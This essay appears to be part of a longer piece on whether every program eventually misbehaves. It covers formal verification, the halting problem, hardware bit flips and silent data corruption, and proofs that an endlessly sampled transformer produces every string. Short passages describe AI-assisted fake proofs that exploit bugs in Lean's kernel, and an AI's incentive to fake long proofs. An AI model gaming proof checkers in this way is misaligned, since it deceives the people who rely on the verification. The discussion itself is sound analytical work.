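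Many other machines never go wrong. Wolfram counts 8,934 three-state machines that add 1 correctly to every number, and proves by induction that one of the two-state machines does so. He still argues that proof has no fundamental advantage over running the program, since looking for a proof may take as much effort as looking for a bug. That is fair as long as nobody knows whether a proof exists, but a known proof covers infinitely many cases, which no finite run can do.

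### Does it matter that yes is trivial?

For the claim about every program, it doesn't. A universal claim has no exemption for boring cases.

Still, people who make the claim usually have more useful software in mind, and Wolfram gives a reason to think useful software is different. He argues that there is no point in running a program if you can foresee everything it will do. A program worth running must therefore be able to surprise us, and he expects some of the surprises to be bugs. One answer is that people do run yes, because they need to send the "y" lines to another program. A better answer is that you can often prove a program meets its specification without foreseeing everything it will do. For example, you can prove that a sorted list will be in order without knowing what it will contain. Wolfram himself describes a program that is supposed to double the length of a row of cells.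 Its patterns look chaotic, yet a short argument shows that they always settle down to the right answer.

Engineers have also proved properties of practical software. The best-known example is probably seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. An operating system is not designed to finish, so such a proof has to cover requests arriving in any order for as long as the machine is on. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program should.

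In a more recent case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes removing the theorems, so that they wouldn't discourage the attacker, and having a Claude agent attack the code. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on nearly 106 million generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified part.

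It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. That part crashed on a 156-byte file that declared a size of several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on, and could make it allocate far too little memory for incoming data. The post compares this with tests of CompCert that Yang and colleagues published in 2011, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

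So the guarantee covers only what was proved, which is a serious limitation for anyone who runs the whole system. But if the runtime and the hardware work correctly, lean-zip will return the right data for the trillionth file as surely as for the first.

### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes cite the halting problem as a reason why nobody can prove what a program will do. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose there were such an algorithm, H. Then one could write a program G that takes the text of a program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G stops if H outputs "no" and loops forever if H outputs "yes". When G is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about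 G.

Rice's theorem extends the result from whether programs stop to what they compute. If some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it always returns the square of its input.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program behaves like yes, printing only "y" forever. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M one step at a time, prints "y" after each step, and prints "n" if M ever stops. The new program prints only "y" exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could always recognise programs that print only "y" would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

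These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the induction for yes. Undecidability even counts against the claim. If every program eventually printed something other than "y", an algorithm could answer "it will misbehave" every time and always be right. Since no algorithm can decide the question, some programs must never misbehave.

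Some programs can't be proved to behave correctly from the usual axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes one that works through every theorem that follows from ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from ZFC itself. Stefan O'Rear built a Turing machine of this kind with only 1,919 states, comparable to a Python program of one or two hundred lines. If such a program printed "y" after each theorem and "n" on finding a contradiction, mathematicians believe it would never misbehave, but they couldn't prove this from ZFC.

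Symons and Horner (2019) point out in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that a thousand-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2^100 paths through it, or about 10^30, which is too many for testers to try. They also argue that nobody can completely verify software that has to implement arithmetic. However, their result concerns a general method for all cases of interest, and they accept that people can verify small systems. Wolfram's two-state machine does a little arithmetic, and there is a proof that it adds 1 correctly to every whole number.

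### When the proof is wrong

Critics of program verification argued in the 1970s that a formal proof of a real program would deserve little trust. Mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read the proof, used it and looked for errors in it. Nobody would do that for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. The critics also feared that engineers who thought a program could not fail would leave out precautions that would limit the damage if it did fail.

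Today a computer usually checks long proofs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this, but the kernel can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a checker that other programmers had written independently. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small example on 28 July and that they had a fix ready an hour after the report.

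Brossard (2026) concluded in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a second checker had not been enough. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, and Kumar's proof got past it by exploiting a separate one. Independent checkers are therefore still worth having, though they help less against somebody trying to fool them all. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such exploits because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Lean had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used.

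Sometimes the kernel works properly but a proof relies on a faulty assumption. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of Lean that "proved" the theorem. The code uses a function for cutting up text that gave one result under Lean's logical definition and another once compiled, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. A reader could have caught the trick by asking Lean to list the proof's assumptions, which included trust in the compiler.

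These cases are good reasons to be cautious about long proofs, especially those that a capable AI has an incentive to fake. They have little bearing on yes, because its proof takes only a paragraph and a reader can check it by hand, without a proof assistant.

### Doing exactly what the specification says

A program can also meet its specification and still do harm, as when yes confirms the deletion of files the user wanted to keep. Montfort observes that yes automates a process in which the designers wanted a person to read each question.

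Symons and Horner point out that if the only requirement is to cut a piece of wood, a stick of dynamite meets it as well as a saw does. The theorem about lean-zip has a similar gap. Taken alone, it would also be true of two functions that left the data unchanged and so compressed nothing.

Defenders of the claim could therefore redefine misbehaviour as anything the user didn't want. Whether yes misbehaves would then depend on the program that reads its output. Montfort imagines a world in which installation scripts ask whether the user minds if they go ahead, so that "n" lets them continue and "y" stops them. The output of yes would be the same there as in our world, but it would have the opposite effect. The harm would come at the first question that should be answered "no", whether that was the first question or the fiftieth, and would not build up with running time.

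Even by this standard, the claim that every program eventually misbehaves is false. Endler measured the speed of yes by sending its output through a counter to `/dev/null`, a Unix file that discards whatever it receives. No program in this test is waiting for input to a prompt, and a user who wants a steady supply of "y" gets one until they press Control-C.

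## How real computers fail when programs run for a long time

The proof about yes assumes that the machine carries out every instruction correctly, but real machines sometimes don't. If the claim is about programs running on physical machines, these errors are enough to make every program misbehave eventually, however good its code.

### What can happen to yes

Most of the events that end a run of yes are harmless. If the program reading its output closes, yes stops. If the output goes to a file, the disk eventually fills up, which takes a little over eight minutes for an empty one-terabyte disk at two gigabytes a second. GNU's yes then reports an error and exits, as its manual requires. The file may end in a lone "y", which the specification allows. A power cut ends the run with no error report, but a machine that is off accepts no output, so the run doesn't break the progress condition.

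Computers store "y" as 01111001 and "x" as 01111000, so one flipped bit turns the first into the second. GNU's 2018 version keeps resending the same 1,024-byte buffer, so if the last bit of one "y" in it flips, every 512th line will be "x" until somebody stops the program. That breaks the specification even though the code has no mistake. A flip in the program's instructions could instead make it crash, which breaks the progress condition but prints nothing wrong.

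### Counters that overflow and clocks that drift

Some programs contain faults that only a long run will expose. A 32-bit counter has 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible values, so if it counts milliseconds, it goes back to zero after about 49.7 days. A program that compares counter readings to decide which of two events came first will get the order wrong if the counter resets between them.

A 32-bit counter that reserves one bit for the sign and counts hundredths of a second overflows after 2^31 hundredths, or about 248.6 days. The Boeing 787's generator control units almost certainly had such a counter in their software. The FAA (2015), the US aviation regulator, warned that a 787 with its power on continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current, and that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft. The counter would overflow and put all the units into failsafe mode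 at the same moment. Having several units was no protection, because they ran the same software and had started counting together. The FAA told airlines to switch the power off periodically, which resets the counter. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced these periodic shutdowns with new software.

In 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 people. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the battery had been running for over 100 hours and that a software problem made its tracking less accurate the longer it ran.

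The battery's clock counted tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the software cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each tick, 36,000 times an hour. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* quotes errors of 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The software used the time of the last radar detection to predict where the Scud would appear next. At 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO uses as an example, a missile travels about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds.

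These cases are the best support for the claim, because the passage of time did cause the failures. But they are faults in particular programs, and programmers can fix them. A 64-bit millisecond counter lasts about 585 million years. A 32-bit one wraps round after 49.7 days, but if the program subtracts one reading from another and ignores the overflow, the difference is still correct for any interval shorter than that. The loop in yes doesn't keep track of elapsed time.

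### Software ageing

Engineers say software ages when it performs worse the longer it runs, even though its code hasn't changed. A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory from the operating system without returning it. A server program that leaks 100 bytes per request and handles 50 requests a second loses 432 megabytes a day, and would use up 16 gigabytes of free memory in 37 days. Programs can also age by leaving files open, by breaking their free memory into pieces too small to use, or by accumulating rounding errors, as the Patriot's software did.

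Restarting helps because it returns the program to its starting state. The operating system reclaims the memory, and the clock begins again at zero. If the Patriot's operators had restarted it every eight hours, the clock error would never have exceeded 0.0275 seconds, in which time a missile travels about 46 metres.

A program that is certain to fail if left running can still be used indefinitely without failing, provided that every run is safe for its first N steps, whatever inputs arrive. An operator has to remember to restart it before step N each time, and the restart has to clear everything that has built up. Restarting won't repair a file or database that the program has been slowly filling with errors.

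A restart also doesn't repair broken hardware, though it can seem to. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU, the type of chip companies use to train language models, with faulty memory. The GPU passed every test after a reboot, but a month later the same fault was corrupting data again.

### How often memory goes wrong

Servers store extra bits alongside their data as an error-correcting code. A typical code can repair one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. When a server detects an error it can't repair, it normally shuts down. This is much better for a program like yes, because a fault that would have put an "x" in the output ends the run instead.

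*DRAM Errors in the Wild* followed most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. In a year, about a third of them had at least one error that the code repaired, and 1.3 percent had one that it couldn't. The average rate was 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit in a billion hours. At that rate, an error would strike the 8,192 bits of yes's buffer about once every 210 to 580 years. (In practice the buffer would spend most of its time in the processor's own cache, which these figures don't cover.)

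That average is a poor guide to any one machine, however. Of the memory modules that had errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94 percent of the errors. Random strikes would be spread more evenly, so this concentration suggests physical defects, which cause the same error repeatedly. Most computers would probably run yes for much longer than 580 years before a memory error reached the buffer, but in a few it would happen quite soon.

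In *Revisiting Memory Errors in Large-Scale Production Data Centers*, Meza, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern across Facebook's whole fleet of servers, which they studied for fourteen months from July 2013. In an average month, 2.08 percent of servers had repairable errors and 0.03 percent had unrepairable ones. Facebook flagged a server for repair once it had more than 100 repairable errors in a week, while Google had waited for the first unrepairable one. Meza and colleagues estimate that the stricter policy may reduce unrepairable errors by a factor of up to 2.8, so the hazard depends partly on when operators repair their servers.

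For newer memory, *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) gives 17 to 23 faults per chip in a billion hours that a standard code can't repair, depending on the manufacturer. That is about one per chip every 5,000 to 6,600 years, but a server with 288 such chips would have one every 17 to 23 years. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports 0.07 memory errors per device per month in 100,000 ByteDance servers, compared with 35 in 15,000 Huawei AI accelerators. The accelerators used an early type of the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Reported failure rates for this kind of memory have since fallen from about 5,600 to about 90 per device in a billion hours, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

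Most home computers lack error correction. In March 2026 a Mozilla engineer who posts as gabrielesvelto looked at a week's crash reports from the Firefox browser. Of about 470,000 reports, about 25,000 showed signs of a flipped bit. The engineer thinks the true share could be 10 percent, because the test is conservative. The post acknowledges that faulty machines crash more often and so send more reports. These numbers therefore don't show how many computers are faulty.

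### Processors that miscalculate

Error correction protects data in memory, but it does much less to catch a processor that adds two numbers and gets the wrong answer. Engineers call such an error silent data corruption if it causes no crash or alarm. It is the failure most likely to make a correct program on a good server print something wrong.

Facebook began investigating silent data corruption in 2018, and its 2021 paper *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* reported hundreds of faulty processors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million compute chips in Google's data centres have defects that the manufacturers' tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 in every million corrupt data silently. That figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven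 types of machine, and it is a lower bound because the tests don't find every bad chip. The typical bad processor gave about one wrong output every 51 days of checking. Google now keeps a changing pool of more than 3,000 suspect or faulty servers for testing, out of a fleet with many millions of processors, according to *ITHICA* (2026).

The most recent records come from training language models. Lei and colleagues ran a checking system at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours, and it caught 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a single GPU would average one incident about every 220 years, but a training job on 10,000 GPUs would average one every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Every fault recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. Incidents became rarer as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs,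 falling from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs at the same company. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40 percent appeared around a year after. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time. Zheng and colleagues blame wear, in which heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Mitra and colleagues put more weight on manufacturing defects, including some that emerge only after the chip has been in use. Forty percent of 23 GPUs is about nine, so I wouldn't read too much into the exact timing.

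Many of these faults appear only in particular calculations. When Zheng and colleagues reran the computations that had exposed faults, some GPUs gave wrong results every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. A processor with a faulty multiplier might run yes perfectly, because yes doesn't multiply anything.

These records don't show a constant hazard on every machine. If one chip in a thousand is defective from the start and the others are sound, the chips are like the program that tosses a coin once and then always or never misbehaves. Such defects would affect 0.1 percent of machines, however long the rest ran. Wear and radiation support the claim better, because a chip that has worked for years can still wear out, and radiation can strike any chip at any time.

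### Radiation and the Airbus A320

The evidence that cosmic rays flip bits in computers at ground level is weak, even though they are the standard explanation. In *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024) compared the error logs of two computer clusters in Barcelona with measurements of neutrons, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The larger cluster had over 25,000 memory modules and logged 4.5 million repaired and 71 unrepaired errors in about two years. The smaller one had no error correction. When idle, it ran an endless loop that wrote a value to memory and checked it on the next pass, and it found 25 million errors this way. Boixaderas and colleagues found no sign in either log that errors depended on cosmic rays. Both clusters were only 100 metres above sea level, though, and they want others to repeat the analysis at higher altitudes, where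 the air gives less protection.

Airliners fly much higher, and on 28 November 2025 Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the warning covered about 6,000 jets. It followed a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark on which the aircraft pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft lost a little height before flying on normally.

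Aviation Week's *EASA orders immediate Airbus A320 flight control software changes* reports that Airbus's first assessment named a malfunctioning flight-control computer only as a possible contributing factor, so the case doesn't prove that radiation caused this dive. The aircraft had the newest software, and Airbus determined that going back to the previous version would remove the risk. Software can affect whether a particle striking a chip causes a malfunction, even though it can't prevent the strike.

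### Why a finite noisy machine almost surely fails

Suppose that a machine has N parts, and that at every step each part has the same chance p of doing the wrong thing, independently of the others and of the past. Suppose also that from any state, some pattern of faults over the next m steps would produce a forbidden output. If q is the smaller of p and 1 − p, that pattern has a probability of at least

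q^(N × m).

For a real computer this number is extremely small, but it never shrinks. The chance of misbehaviour in each block of m steps is at least this large, so the machine almost surely misbehaves eventually.

Redundancy can postpone this for a very long time. Let several copies of a machine do the same calculation and take a majority vote after each step, then reset any copy that was outvoted. If each copy is wrong one time in a thousand, and the vote itself never goes wrong, the results are:

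| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority at each step | Average number of steps before one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 3 in a million | about 330,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million | about 100 million |
| 7 | about 3.5 in 100 billion | about 29 billion |

Each extra pair of copies multiplies the expected life by roughly 300, so life grows exponentially with the number of copies.

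The weak point is the vote. If a single device counts the votes and errs once in a million steps, the system errs at least that often, however many copies it has. John von Neumann addressed this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable organisms from unreliable components. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and at regular intervals restored the majority signal across the bundle, using parts that could fail like all the others.

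Andrei Toom later found a simple way for a memory to repair itself. The memory is a square grid of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. If a block of cells is wrong, the cell at its north-east corner has two correct neighbours, so it changes to the correct value. That exposes the next cells, and the block wears away from the corner until it is gone. Toom proved that if faults are rare enough, an infinite grid that starts with every cell at 0 will keep most of its cells at 0 for ever.

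Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, explains how to get from a grid that remembers one bit to a computer. The computer is a row of simple cells, and each cell is stored many times over on its own square grid. Before each step of the calculation, the machine applies Toom's rule within every grid to clean up errors. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) extends the idea to a machine that reads and writes a single tape.

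*Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* notes that a finite noisy grid always "mixes", meaning it eventually loses all trace of its starting state. A larger grid takes exponentially longer to mix. To compute reliably for T steps, the sides of the grid need to grow only with the logarithm of T, much as the number of safety checks did earlier. But no fixed size is enough for every T, so a machine that must compute reliably without a time limit has to be infinite or keep growing.

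Physics makes it difficult to build a large computer that corrects its own errors. Correcting an error destroys information, because the damaged state and the sound one both end up the same, and destroying information produces heat. In a three-dimensional block, the heat has to escape through the surface, which grows more slowly than the volume. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* accepts that nobody could build its three-dimensional design to arbitrary size. A reversible design would avoid destroying information, but *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) reports that noise quickly erases what such a design stores.

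Even in Toom's infinite grid, some cells are wrong at every moment. The theorem shows only that any given cell is probably right at any given time, but yes must never output a wrong character. If the output came from one cell, a wrong character would almost surely appear eventually. To prevent this, whoever read the output would have to take a vote among more and more cells as time passed, and count the votes with ever fewer mistakes.

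The theorems also assume that faults are rare, brief and roughly independent, but the faults at ByteDance recurred on the same GPUs, and the 787's control units would all have failed together. Replacing bad parts deals with the first problem, and using different software in each control unit might help with the second, but Toom's model includes neither.

The floor q^(N × m) depends on the number of parts and how often they fail. The only assumption about the program is that some pattern of faults leads to a forbidden output, which holds even for a program that has been proved correct, just as it does for one full of bugs. Almost sure failure is therefore a property of the fixed, noisy machine, not evidence of a mistake in the program. Programmers can still limit the damage. For example, if yes refilled its buffer before every write, a flipped bit in the buffer would spoil one line instead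 of one in every 512 for the rest of the run.

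## The proof that an unrestricted language model eventually produces every output

A language model can misbehave at random even on perfect hardware, because it chooses each token by sampling. The most common kind of model will eventually produce every possible text, including harmful ones, if it writes for long enough. Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, but that alone isn't enough to prove this result.

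The toy network from Du and colleagues, which may run for ever although its chance of stopping is always positive, shows why. It has only two tokens, the letter "a" and the end token. The network stores a single number, which starts at 0 and grows by one at each step. This number is the score of "a", while the end token's score is always 0. Softmax therefore gives the end token, at step t, a chance of

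e^0 / (e^t + e^0) = 1/(e^t + 1).

If the text has not already ended, its chance of ending is 50 percent at t = 0, 27 percent at t = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at t = 10. These chances have a finite sum, so the text may never end. The probability that it ends is about 0.70.

Whether the text almost surely ends depends on how fast the gap between the scores grows. In a second example, the score of "a" grows only like the logarithm of t. The end token's chance is then 1/(t+1), and the text almost surely ends. A positive chance at every step isn't necessary either, since a model whose end token has a 10 percent chance at even steps and no chance at odd ones is also almost sure to stop.

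### Why a transformer has a floor

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, can't behave like the first toy network. Du and colleagues prove this for every transformer with a fixed number of layers. Their proof follows the model's internal values, which are lists of numbers called vectors, from the first layer to the last:

1. Each token enters as a vector from a finite table, plus a code for its position whose entries lie between −1 and 1. All possible inputs therefore fit inside a region of fixed size.
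2. Each layer begins with attention, which replaces every vector with a weighted average of vectors in the context. The weights add up to one, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector that goes into it. A context of a million tokens therefore has the same limit as a context of ten.
3. The rest of the layer transforms each vector by continuous functions, meaning functions without sudden jumps. Applied to a bounded region that includes its own edges, such functions give another region of the same type.
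4. The number of layers is finite, so the final vectors also fit inside a region of fixed size, however long the text is.
5. The end token's probability is a continuous function of the final vector and is positive everywhere in that region. Such a function reaches a smallest value, which must be positive too.

The probability of the end token never falls below this smallest value. The toy network has no such minimum because it performs another round of calculation on its stored number for each new token, so the number can grow without limit. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same number of layers for every token.

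The size of the floor depends on the scores. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps matter. If no two scores ever differ by more than D, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then every token has a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^D).

With 100,000 tokens and a largest gap of 30, the floor is about 1 in 10^18.

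The proof works for any token, not just the end token. Because the vocabulary is finite, the tokens' floors have a minimum, δ, which is a floor for every token.

Ordinary training is unlikely to reduce a token's probability to zero. As Aboulalaâ explains, training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave such a token a probability of zero, the penalty would be infinite. Real text also contains mistakes and oddities, so even an ungrammatical sentence has a small, nonzero probability.

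### From one token to every string

Take any string of L tokens. Whatever the model has written so far, the chance that its next L tokens spell out that string is at least δ^L. Now divide the output into consecutive blocks of L tokens, as in the proof about monkeys. The chance that none of the first m blocks matches the string is at most

(1 − δ^L)^m,

which falls to zero as m grows. Unlike the monkey's, a model's probabilities can change as much as they like with the context, provided they never fall below δ.

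The result also holds for all finite strings at once. They fit in a single infinite list, and each has probability zero of never appearing. The probability that at least one never appears is at most the sum of these zeros, which is zero. Endless sampling therefore almost surely produces every finite string infinitely often.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. If a developer keeps retraining the model, each version has its own floor, and the floors could shrink towards zero.
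- The computer does exact arithmetic, whereas a real one rounds and can turn a tiny probability into zero.
- The program draws from all the tokens, with no truncated sampling and no filter on the result.
- Generation never ends.

The last assumption conflicts with what Du and colleagues set out to prove. The end token's probability has a floor, like any other token's, so a model that stops when it draws the end token will almost surely stop. To sample endlessly, an operator has to remove the end token from the draw, ignore it, or start a new response whenever one ends.

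The proof also depends on random sampling, without which a transformer cannot produce most long texts. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) counts the sequences that a transformer can output for at least one prompt. It proves that the maximum length of these sequences grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond a critical length, the share of all sequences that the transformer can produce falls exponentially, even with unlimited context and computing time. Under full random sampling, every sequence has a positive chance after any prompt, so this limit can apply only when the prompt determines the output, for example when the program always takes the most likely token.

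### The dispute over endless repetition

In January 2023, Jan K published a post about "semiotic physics" on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The post treats a text as the path of a moving system and the language model as its law of motion. Its first proposition is that the probability of any particular sequence approaches zero as the sequence grows longer.

Readers found a counterexample in the post itself. Jan K had made a small OpenAI model "toss coins" by allowing it only the tokens 0 and 1. After four or five identical results in a row, the model tended to predict the same result again with high probability. If the probability of each further zero reached 1, an endless run of zeros would have a positive probability.

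One commenter replied that softmax can never give a token a probability of exactly 1, but that the proposition is still false. Suppose that after n zeros the chance of another is 1 − 1/n^1.001. The chances of a different token then add up to a finite number, so the zeros can go on for ever with positive probability. The commenter thought the proposition would be true for a model with a finite context, since every token would then have some minimum probability above zero.

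In February, Jan K accepted that the first two propositions had been incorrect as stated. The second concerned the total chance of getting from one token to another in a given number of steps, and its proof had originally been left as an exercise for the reader. The corrected version adds a "non-degenerate" condition, which requires that, for some fixed ε above zero, no token has a probability higher than 1 − ε, except perhaps at finitely many steps. Jan K argued that finite precision makes this reasonable in practice, provided the computer rounds the highest probability to something below 1. Rounding can also take it to exactly 1. Jan K now concedes in the post that a model in a very strong repeating loop might break the condition, though according to a footnote, even fairly weak models tend to leave some chance of escape.

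With an unbounded context, the argument can therefore fail for neural networks in general, as the first toy network shows. It still holds for a transformer with a fixed number of layers, because the lower bound found by Du and colleagues is the same at every length. A transformer's chance of writing a 1 may fall for a long time as the number of zeros grows, but it has to stay above δ.

### Language models as Markov chains

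A real model reads only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. Once the window is full, the model drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. This allows a simpler proof that doesn't involve vectors. Because the vocabulary and the window are both finite, there are only finitely many possible contexts, and so only finitely many next-token probabilities. The smallest of these probabilities is the floor.

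*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) develops this view. A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with the chances of each move depending only on the current state. Here the state is the text in the window. Cleo Nardo had made the same observation in a 2023 blog post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*.

Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that it approaches from any prompt. Once the window fills, it stays full. From any full window, the model can reach any other by writing out its contents, because every token needed has a positive probability. So any harmful string that fits in the window has a positive long-run frequency, even if the prompt was harmless.

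How quickly a chain settles down is called its mixing time. Zekri and colleagues bound it with ε, the smallest chance of getting from one full window to another in K steps, where K is the length of the window. After n steps, the chance of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1),

with n/K rounded down.

They tried this on a very small transformer with two tokens and a window of three, which has only 14 possible states. They trained it on 40 digits, each fixed by whether the sum of the previous three was odd or even. Then they varied the temperature, the number the program divides every score by before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2 the chain settled after about 30 steps, and at 1 it took about 300. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps.

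Low temperatures have a large effect because they widen the gaps between scores. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 10. The lower-scoring token has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 1, and about 1 in 150 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2 the gap becomes 50 and the chance falls to about 1 in 5 × 10^21. The theorem applies at all three temperatures, so the model eventually reaches every state even at 0.2.

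For a full-sized model, the bound on mixing time is useless in practice. Zekri and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 10^9,632 possible moves between states. It has more than 10^9,600 full windows. The probabilities of reaching each of them in K steps add up to one, so the smallest is below 10^−9,600, and the bound guarantees nothing until the model has run for at least about 10^9,600 steps. The model may well get close to its long-run distribution much sooner, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

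### How long the wait can be

If δ is 1 in 10^18, the floor argument guarantees a ten-token command a chance of only about 1 in 10^180 per block. For a machine that writes a billion tokens a second, it guarantees only that the average wait is at most about 10^165 years.

That upper limit on the wait assumes that all ten tokens have the lowest possible probability, but once a model has begun a familiar command, the rest is usually quite likely. Suppose the first token has a chance of one in a million, and each of the other nine has a chance of one half once the earlier ones are in place. The whole command then has a chance of about 2 × 10^−9 at each step. At 100 tokens a second, it would appear after about two months on average. The proof shows only that the probabilities aren't zero, so somebody has to measure them to find out which case is closer to the truth.

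Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, give a reason to expect that most strings are out of practical reach. They measure a text's average surprisal per token, which is higher when the model that generated the text gave its tokens lower probabilities. In a long text, this average is very likely to be close to the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. The texts for which this holds form a "typical set", a vanishingly small share of all grammatically correct strings. If a model's uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens, it has roughly 4^100, or about 10^60, typical texts of 100 tokens, while a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^500 strings of that length.

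This doesn't contradict the proof that every string appears, because Mudireddy and colleagues consider one long text as a whole, while the floor argument concerns a short string that may appear anywhere in it. The typical set also offers little protection, since a typical text can contain a disastrous command. A command with a chance of 2 × 10^−9 carries about 29 bits of surprise, but in a text of a million tokens that adds only about 0.00003 bits per token to the average.

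### When the response ends first

Most responses last for a few hundred tokens and then stop, so the harmful output has to appear before the end token does. Suppose that at every step the model has a chance s of ending and a chance b of producing something forbidden. The forbidden output can come at the first step, or at the second if neither event happened at the first, and so on:

b + (1 − b − s)b + (1 − b − s)²b + … = b/(b + s).

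Let s be 0.002, so that responses average about 500 tokens, and let b be 2 × 10^−9, roughly the chance of the command in the earlier example. The forbidden output then has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing before the response ends.

A response's hazard, seen from the start, shrinks towards zero over time, even though both chances stay constant while the model is writing. This is because a response that has ended can no longer misbehave, and as time passes, a response without a failure is more and more likely to have ended. The hazards add up to about one in a million, so failure is not certain, as it would be if the hazard stayed constant.

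In a real model, s and b both change with the context. If b is never more than a millionth of s, the chance of a forbidden output before the end is still at most about one in a million, because it depends on the ratio of b to s. The risk can rise when the end token becomes unlikely, as in the repeating loops that Jan K described. If s fell to 0.000002 and b stayed the same, the chance would rise to about one in a thousand.

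### A string is not misbehaviour everywhere

The proof is about strings of tokens, while most specifications are about what a string does. A command that deletes a database is harmless in a security manual, and it's the right output if the user asked for it. Even in an agent, it has an effect only if it's in the form that the surrounding program parses as an instruction.

The proof applies directly if the specification forbids the string in every context. If the specification forbids it only in certain circumstances, the proof applies when those circumstances recur infinitely often. The floor on the probability holds whatever a user or another program has put into the context, so the model has a chance of at least δ^L of producing the string at each opportunity. Over infinitely many opportunities, it will almost surely do so. But if the operator permanently removes the agent's access to the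 database after a week, the agent may well never delete it, even if it later outputs the deletion command infinitely often.

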